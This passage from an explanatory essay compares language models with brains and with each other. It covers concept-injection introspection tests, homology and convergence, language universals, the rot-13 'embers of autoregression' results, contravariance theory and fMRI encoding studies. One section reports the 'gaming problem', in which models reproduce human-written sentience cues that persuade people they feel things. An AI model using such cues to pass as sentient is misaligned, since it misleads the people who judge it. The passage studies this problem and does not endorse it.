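Language models have no such ancestors. Donald Davidson imagined a similar case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and creates an exact copy of a man. The copy behaves just like the original but has no evolutionary history, so on the classic theory its states represent nothing. In Nicholas Shea's version of the theory, functions can also come from learning, so the copy's states could acquire content once it had interacted with the world and received feedback on its successes and failures. By the same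 reasoning, a language model's states could acquire content through training.

We still have to work out the state's function. If training rewarded a model only for predicting text, that function might be to track what people write about patients rather than the patients themselves. According to the paper, researchers should therefore identify the state that carries the content, show which later parts of the model use it, and explain how it contributes to success or failure at a task. Outputs can show when a model succeeds or fails, but we need to look inside the model to find which state later layers use.

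### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model what it is representing may not reveal its representations. Models learn from many descriptions of people examining their own thoughts, so two models may describe their "inner states" in similar words without either having examined anything. Even a correct description may be a learned phrase, as when a model calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to do so.

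Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested such reports against a known internal change. The method, called concept injection, is a form of steering:

1. Record the model's activations on "Tell me about dust" and subtract the average for the same request about other words. The difference is a vector for dust.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a thought into its network, and ask whether it notices one.
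3. Add the vector to the residual stream while the model answers. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model says it has noticed something before it mentions the word, identifies the concept correctly and remains coherent.

The requirement that a model notice an injected thought before naming it matters because steering the model towards dust can make it talk about dust anyway. If we asked what it was thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then choose the word that the vector had made more likely. To say yes when asked whether it notices an injected thought, the model has to respond to more than that word's increased likelihood.

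Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. The publicly released versions of Claude gave no false alarms in 100 control trials. Injecting concepts also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so the vectors weren't just making it agree. Random vectors could produce reports too, but they had to be stronger, and even then only 9 of 100 trials succeeded.

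Other versions were less reliable. Some models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported thoughts that nobody had injected. Base models had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none did better than chance overall. A confident report from one of these models would be very weak evidence of an injected thought, even if it used the same words as a correct report from Opus 4.1.

We can use these rates to estimate how strongly a report supports the conclusion that there was an injection. With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. Opus 4.1 would then be at least six or seven times as likely to report an injection when there was one as when there wasn't. The absence of a report is much weaker evidence against an injection, because the model fails to report 80% of them. If the chance of an injection were 50% beforehand, the absence of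 a report would lower it only to about 44%.

These estimates apply only to this artificial setup. When Lindsey asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the injections, Opus 4.1 said yes more often with an injection (42%) than without (20%), but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the concept. It also described injected thoughts as "overly intense" or standing out unnaturally, but the experiment can't confirm those details. Lindsey found indirect evidence that the model represents the fact that it has a thought, but did not locate such a representation.

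In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into a model's previous answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the "bread" vector into the activations from before that answer, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the model's internal state.

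Two models that both passed these tests wouldn't necessarily share a representation. Lindsey built each vector from the activations of the model being tested, so a correct report of "dust" shows that a model can identify its own pattern for dust. It doesn't show whether another model's pattern has the same structure.

### From a predictive variable to a mechanism

Behaviour alone can support the claim that two models act as if they hold similar beliefs. If their values of z agree on new cases and predict their decisions in new situations, an outsider can justifiably say that both act on similar estimates of disease risk. This could be true even if one model were a lookup table and the other a transformer. Complete output probabilities would reveal more, but they determine only the final vectors, and only up to a linear transformation.

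Showing that a particular direction or circuit carries the estimate requires access to the model's internals. Smolin and Wilder suggest that the behavioural method can still help by specifying precisely which behaviour interpretability researchers should try to explain. For instance, researchers could train a probe to read z from the activations before a model starts to write its reasoning, then shift the activations along the probe's direction. If this direction carries the belief, then the stated probability, the screening decisions and the bets should all change by the amounts that the fitted formula predicts. If only the stated probability changes, the model has at least two ways of producing its answers, even though one number was enough to predict them all.

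## How do trained systems differ from evolved minds?

People often draw conclusions about an animal's mind without looking inside its brain. Chimpanzees sometimes put an arm around the loser of a fight, and many researchers take this as a sign that chimpanzees and people share some of the psychology behind comforting. That inference rests partly on what chimpanzees do and partly on how they evolved. A chatbot can also write a comforting message, but its history is very different, and most of that inference's premises either fail for it or need changing.

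### Common ancestors and common problems

Biologists distinguish two main reasons why species resemble each other. Homology is similarity that comes from a common ancestor. A human arm, a bat's wing and a whale's flipper contain the same bones in the same order, although they do different jobs. In convergent evolution, species that face similar problems independently evolve similar solutions. Octopuses and vertebrates both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor had no eye that complex. The two eyes are also built differently, since the vertebrate optic nerve passes through the retina and leaves a blind spot, which octopuses don't have.

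Homology is evidence that two species share parts, even when those parts now do different things. If a similarity comes from convergence instead, it is evidence that the species meet the same demands, possibly through different mechanisms.

The argument from chimpanzees relies on homology and on parsimony, the preference for explanations that need fewer separate events. Suppose comforting in humans depends on a mechanism M. Either M arose once, in an ancestor of both species, or M arose in the human line and a different mechanism with the same effect arose in the chimpanzee line. If each origin has a probability of 1 in 100, a single origin is 100 times as likely as two. If the behaviour evolves easily, with a probability of 1 in 2, a single origin is only twice as likely. The argument also weakens for distant relatives, because their separate lines have had more time to evolve different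 mechanisms.

Even closely related species can differ in their abilities when they face different problems. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023), a study of language models, gives the example of Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and find them months later. These birds do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which are related to them but depend much less on buried food.

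### From shared grammar to shared minds

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar argument about people. He held that a single language could reveal a principle common to all languages. Humans aren't adapted to learn one language rather than another, so if a child could not learn English without already having some principle, children everywhere must have it. Chomsky called these shared principles universal grammar.

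Joseph Greenberg, another linguist, instead compared many languages and looked for patterns. Evans and Levinson (2009), in *The myth of language universals*, use his four types of universal to argue that strict ones are rare:

| Type | Proposed example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| All languages have X | Every language has vowels | Sign languages don't |
| Most languages have X | Languages mark negation by adding something to the sentence | Classical Tamil removes the tense marking instead |
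| If a language has X, it has Y | A language with a special form for two things also has a plural | In Nen, the basic verb form is for two, and one ending covers both "one" and "three or more" |
| If a language has X, it tends to have Y | Languages that put the verb before the object tend to have prepositions | Holds as a tendency |

Languages differ in whether they allow recursion, the ability to put one clause inside another without limit, which some linguists regard as the core of human language. Kayardild, an Australian language, allows only one level of embedding. Pirahã, an Amazonian language, has none, according to the linguist Daniel Everett.

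Evans and Levinson think the remaining tendencies have other explanations. For example, prepositions often develop from verbs, so a language that puts verbs before their objects tends to put prepositions before their nouns. This shared order also lets listeners use one strategy for both kinds of phrase. In the published debate, a commentator added that some forms may be common because they are easier to learn.

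Languages also inherit features from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. The world's roughly 7,000 languages fall into perhaps 300 to 400 groups, and two languages from the same group provide much less evidence than two independent cases. Similarly, the 25 models discussed earlier that all compare time to a river are not 25 independent cases.

Evans and Levinson's conclusions are controversial. Cognition and Culture's *Is there a language instinct?* describes a debate in which Steven Pinker and Ray Jackendoff defended a universal language faculty and Michael Tomasello declared universal grammar dead. *Against taking linguistic diversity at “face value”* (2009) objects that Evans and Levinson merely assert that no substantial theory could find unity beneath the diversity, and argues against them with evidence from Tlingit and Warlpiri. Chomsky, Tecumseh Fitch and Marc Hauser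 replied to the Pirahã example that people may have a capacity their language doesn't use. Evans and Levinson answer that people can also learn to ride bicycles, but nobody concludes from this that we evolved a faculty for cycling.

Both sides accept that humans share much cognitive machinery. Evans and Levinson report that speakers of very different languages seem to use largely the same brain pathways. They also argue that all languages can express nested thoughts, even without nested grammar. A speaker can say "The dog might bark. The postman might run away" and leave the listener to work out that the second event depends on the first. If they are right, similar minds can produce very different outputs, and the features those outputs share may come more from history and usefulness than from any innate rule.

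### When the training data came from people

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so we should expect it to sound human whatever happens inside it. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call a version of this the gaming problem. They explain in YFile (2023), York University's news site, that a system that feels nothing can use human-written training data to mimic the behaviour that persuades people it is sentient, even if it has no intention to deceive them.

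In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch contrasts language models with animals. A mouse hasn't read what humans find persuasive, so when it behaves as if it were in pain, pain is the best explanation. Suppose a mouse would show some behaviour with probability 0.8 if it were in pain and 0.05 if it were not. Starting from even odds, seeing the behaviour raises the probability of pain to 94%. Now suppose a language model in pain would say so with probability 0.8. A model without feelings might write the same words with probability 0.7, because they are common in its training text. Reading them then raises the probability of pain only from 50% to 53%.

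Tests that avoid direct questions can still pick up behavior that models learned from human writing. Scientific American describes an experiment in which researchers gave hermit crabs electric shocks of different strengths and recorded when the crabs abandoned their shells. A later study adapted the idea to language models so that it wouldn't have to rely on what they report about themselves. But the models could respond only in text, and they may have been reproducing a pattern common in stories, where people often give up something valuable to avoid pain. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* argues that even a system with every known marker of sentience might have them only because it had learned to persuade us.

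Andrews and Birch write about sentience, but their argument applies to any trait that people display in writing, including their metaphors for time and their beliefs about risk. It is much weaker for things that people rarely write down, such as which neurons respond to which words. Birch therefore suggests looking for "deep computational markers" beneath the behaviour, though he doesn't claim to know what they are.

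Training on human text could also make human-like internal representations more likely. To predict the next line of a story about grief, a model may need to track who has died and who knows about it, as a human reader does. This is a reason to assign a higher prior probability to such representations, but it doesn't make the model's fluent writing about grief much stronger evidence for them.

### Descent by copying

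Developers often train a new language model by starting from an existing model's weights and training them a little further. This produces something like homology in an unusually direct form, because the new model begins with exactly the same vectors and circuits as the old one. If both models use a certain direction for "flowing", the new one most likely inherited it from the old one, so the similarity doesn't show that training tends to produce that direction. To show that, we would need models with separate starting weights.

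A model can also descend from another by learning from its outputs, without receiving any of its weights. The bird classifiers from an earlier section learned a teacher's answers but lost much of the teacher's information about features such as crest colour. Animals can learn from each other too, but they don't inherit their bodies that way. Languages are a closer comparison, since they borrow words from unrelated languages as well as inheriting them. Historical linguists have methods for telling borrowed words from inherited ones, some of them taken from evolutionary biology. Anyone who compares commercial models has a similar task, often without knowing which model learned from which.

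When a trained model behaves like an evolved species, the resemblance has to come from the human text it was trained on or from convergence on similar solutions, because the two have no common biological ancestor.

### Prediction and survival

Trained systems and evolved minds converge on similar solutions only if they face similar problems. McCoy and colleagues follow the psychologist John Anderson in describing a system's problem by its goal, its environment and the limits on its computation. A language model's main goal in training is to predict the next token, its environment is mostly internet text, and the transformer architecture limits its computation.

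Natural selection spread the genes of animals that left more offspring, and each animal then learned in a body that could be hungry, tired or injured. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, instead calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the prediction error, then shifts all the weights to reduce it. A mistake about the width of a stream may make an animal fall in, but it increases a model's prediction error only if it makes the model worse at predicting what people write about streams.

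The problems that shaped language models and brains overlap, because predicting text well requires information about grammar, objects and people. Models and brains are more likely to be similar where those problems overlap. But a system can also keep traces of a problem it was shaped to solve, even when it now does something else. McCoy and colleagues compare this to the human spine. Our ancestors' bodies evolved for walking on four legs, and standing upright strains the spine and contributes to back pain.

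Language models are easier to experiment on than animals. Researchers with access to a model can train it again from different random weights, change only the training data, run it twice on the same prompt, or replace one activation while keeping everything else the same. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of the eye with a single change, or return a mouse's brain to its exact state a minute ago. Behaviour is weaker evidence about a language model than about a mouse, but researchers have much better ways to check the inferences they draw from it. These checks are harder to do on the largest models, which cost too much to retrain many times and whose weights are often secret.

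### Traces of next-word prediction

McCoy and colleagues asked whether a model's original goal of predicting text affects how it performs on unrelated tasks. One task was decoding rot-13, a cipher that shifts every letter 13 places in the alphabet. Someone who knows the rule can decode any message, whether or not it makes sense.

One experiment started with 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some of the words made a less likely version ("Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"), and shuffling the words of that version made an even less likely one. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded 51% of the likely sentences correctly but only 13% of the least likely ones.

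McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. The most probable answer to a coded message is the one that maximises

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor measures how well the answer fits the code, and the second how likely it is as ordinary text. If the model knew the cipher perfectly, only the correct answer would fit, and the second factor wouldn't matter. Suppose instead that the first factor is nine times as high for "owl" as for "own", but the second is 1,000 times as high for "own" at the end of "a bridge of their". The model would then favour "own" by about 111 to 1. In one test, GPT-4 made this mistake. It also turned "collaborate with otters" into "collaborate with others".

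How often a task appears online mattered as well. Rot-13 is popular for hiding spoilers, and it is about 60 times as common in internet text as the same cipher with a shift of 2, which both GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 decoded much less accurately. When GPT-4 tried a shift of 10, it sometimes gave up on the message altogether and produced a famous quotation, such as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Other tasks showed the same pattern:

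| Task | GPT-4 on the common version | GPT-4 on the rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Make a word from letters in a list of words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Calculate a linear function | Celsius to Fahrenheit: 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse order: 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order: 82% | Descending order: 80% |

The last row is a control. Writers mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 did equally well on both, so reversing an order isn't difficult in itself.

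These results show that a correct answer can mislead us about the method behind it. A person and a model that both decode a rot-13 message may not both know how to shift letters. GPT-4's results on rare shifts and unlikely sentences suggest that it relied heavily on patterns in text. Humans are also sensitive to likely words, and proofreaders overlook errors when they expect a familiar phrase. The results don't identify GPT-4's internal method. McCoy and colleagues compare the model to a system that combines the two factors above, but they don't claim that GPT-4 calculates either of them.

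*Embers of Autoregression* used simple prompts and claimed that rare cases were harder for models, not that models couldn't solve them. A follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024), tested o1, an early OpenAI model trained specifically to reason. It did much better than previous models on many of the tasks, but its results still varied with probability in the same ways.

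Both models are now old, and these ciphers may be easy for current ones. McCoy and colleagues predict that probability affects accuracy only where a model still makes some errors. A perfect score from a newer model would therefore not show whether probability still influences how it works. Researchers could test this by making the tasks harder until errors returned, or by checking whether the model needs longer reasoning for unlikely sentences.

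### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

In 2024, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a reason to expect trained networks and brains to become similar despite their different histories. Under their contravariance principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so two systems that succeed at a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. This seems to fit the finding that networks trained to classify photographs develop early filters that respond to edges at particular angles, much like neurons in the first visual area of the brain, although nobody trained them to imitate neurons.

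Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the idea into theorems in *Contravariance Theory*. They start from two kinds of match between networks. In weak alignment, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's activations at a layer into the other's. In strong alignment, individual neurons match, except for differences in scale.

Their main theorem says that weak alignment at two successive layers forces strong alignment at the earlier one, for the neurons that the task really uses. The reason is that networks apply a nonlinear step to each neuron separately. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose network A has two neurons, and network B's neurons hold the sum and the difference of A's. Before the ReLU, each network's values are a linear function of the other's:

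| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First input | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (2, −4) | (2, 0) |
| Second input | (−2, 3) | (0, 3) | (1, −5) | (1, 0) |

After the ReLU, A gives both inputs the same values but B still distinguishes them, so no map could recover B's values from A's. The networks can therefore stay aligned at the next layer only if their neurons already matched or if the next layer does not depend on the difference.

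The theorem also guarantees that at least a fraction m/d of a layer's neurons have a counterpart, where d is the number of neurons in the layer and m is the minimum number of active nonlinear neurons that any network of this design needs there to solve the task. Harder tasks, in the sense of those that need more active neurons, therefore guarantee more similar networks. In a layer of 1,000 neurons, a task that requires 600 guarantees that 60% match, while one that requires 50 guarantees only 5%.

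A further result, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, extends alignment backwards from a late layer to earlier ones. This helps fill a gap in the identifiability theorem, which covers only the final vectors. But zippering requires minimal networks, in which no neuron is redundant. That excludes tricks such as the neurons without outgoing connections that Braun and colleagues used to disguise a hidden layer. Even among minimal networks, the result fails for a vanishingly small share of possible weights. Training doesn't choose weights at random, though, and Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether it favours these exceptions.

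It is also uncertain how close real models are to minimal. Yamins and Nayebi expect many neurons to be necessary, because language models keep improving as developers increase their size, training data and computing power together. They suggest testing this by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers.

A bigger difficulty is that zippering starts from two networks whose late layers already match after a linear transformation. Yamins and Nayebi write that performance on a hard task ultimately forces the stricter kinds of similarity, but Nielsen and colleagues showed that equal performance doesn't guarantee this initial match.

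Small mismatches can also grow on the way back through the network. Suppose the error can double at each of ten layers. The approximate version of the theorem then guarantees that 90% of the neurons in a layer of 1,000 match with an accuracy of 0.9 only if the mismatch at the late layer is below about 0.001. Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated the growth rates for real architectures, so we don't know whether this example is too pessimistic.

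Some experiments support the general principle that harder tasks leave room for fewer solutions. Yamins and Nayebi cite work by Huang and colleagues on recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. When the tasks were harder, networks with different random starts behaved more alike internally, even though their weights differed more. *The Clock and the Pizza* is also consistent with the principle, since addition around a 59-hour clock may be easy enough to allow several circuits.

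For transformers, the theory predicts that neurons inside the attention and MLP blocks will match across networks, but the individual numbers in the residual stream will not. No nonlinear step acts on those numbers one by one, so a network can rotate them freely. Researchers who look only at the residual stream could miss matching neurons inside the blocks.

The principle applies to solutions to the same task, so it is a better argument for similarity between two language models than between a language model and a person. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts some agreement even between systems with different tasks, but Yamins and Nayebi expect this agreement to be much weaker.

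### Predicting brain activity from a language model

Neuroscientists can test for such agreement by comparing models with brain scans. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 studies that used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity. In 22 of the studies, researchers built what is known as an encoding model:

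1. Play or show a story to people in a scanner, and record the signal from each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue.
2. Run a language model on the same story and save its activations at one layer.
3. Allow for the delay in blood flow, for example by using activations from two to eight seconds earlier.
4. On part of the data, fit a linear map that predicts each voxel's signal from the activations.
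5. Test the map on the rest of the data. The correlation between the predicted and actual signals is the brain score.

López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies generally support a common representation in models and brains. Larger and more capable models tended to have higher brain scores, and one study found that the scores rose with the logarithm of model size. Training on both images and text also tended to raise the scores. The layers that best predicted brain activity were usually in the middle of the model, where other studies have found the most overlap between languages.

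The results for other kinds of training were less consistent. One group found that training models to follow instructions raised brain scores by an average of 6%, but another found no significant benefit after accounting for model size. The review sorted studies by whether their findings supported each hypothesis but did not combine their measurements, so it can't be used to estimate the overall size of the effects.

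Larger models may score higher simply because their activation vectors are longer, which gives the linear map more numbers to work with. Even an untrained network turns different words into different vectors, and the map can pick out a combination of those numbers that correlates with a word's length or its position in a sentence. In a study included in the review, Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design. Once they accounted for what the untrained models could predict, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed.

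Other simple properties of the story can raise scores. Oota and colleagues found that models trained on speech predicted activity in brain areas involved in later stages of language processing, but no longer did so reliably once the contribution of low-level features, such as the sounds of speech, was removed. Kauf and colleagues attribute most of the similarity between text models and the brain's language areas to the meanings of individual words rather than to sentence structure, so a model could score well without combining words as people do.

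Time can also be a confound. Brain signals change slowly, so two scans a few seconds apart look alike whatever the person is hearing. If researchers train the map on one scan and test it on the next, the map can score well by using any activation that changes gradually through the story. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing the map on a separate story.

These confounds probably don't explain everything. Merlin and Toneva controlled for information about individual words and for how well a model predicted the next one, and still found some agreement in language areas. Another study by Oota and colleagues found that specific linguistic properties contribute to the match. Yamins and Nayebi also note that, in vision and some other domains, a network's early layers best match early brain areas and its later layers match later ones. A large number of dimensions alone would not produce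 this order.

Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, an amount closer to what a child might hear, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. More training still improved the models' predictions of text but hardly changed their brain scores, which suggests that language skill can improve without a closer match to the brain. Models seem to learn most of what the scores measure early in training.

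Even a high score that survives these controls mainly supports the weakest of the four claims in the first section, that the same information is present in both systems. The map usually runs only from the model to the brain, so it can ignore anything in the model that the brain lacks. Each voxel also combines the activity of very many neurons, which makes it hard to match individual features. Researchers can test the information's role in the model by ablation, but they can't do this in a healthy person's brain. Brain injuries and temporary stimulation provide only rougher comparisons.
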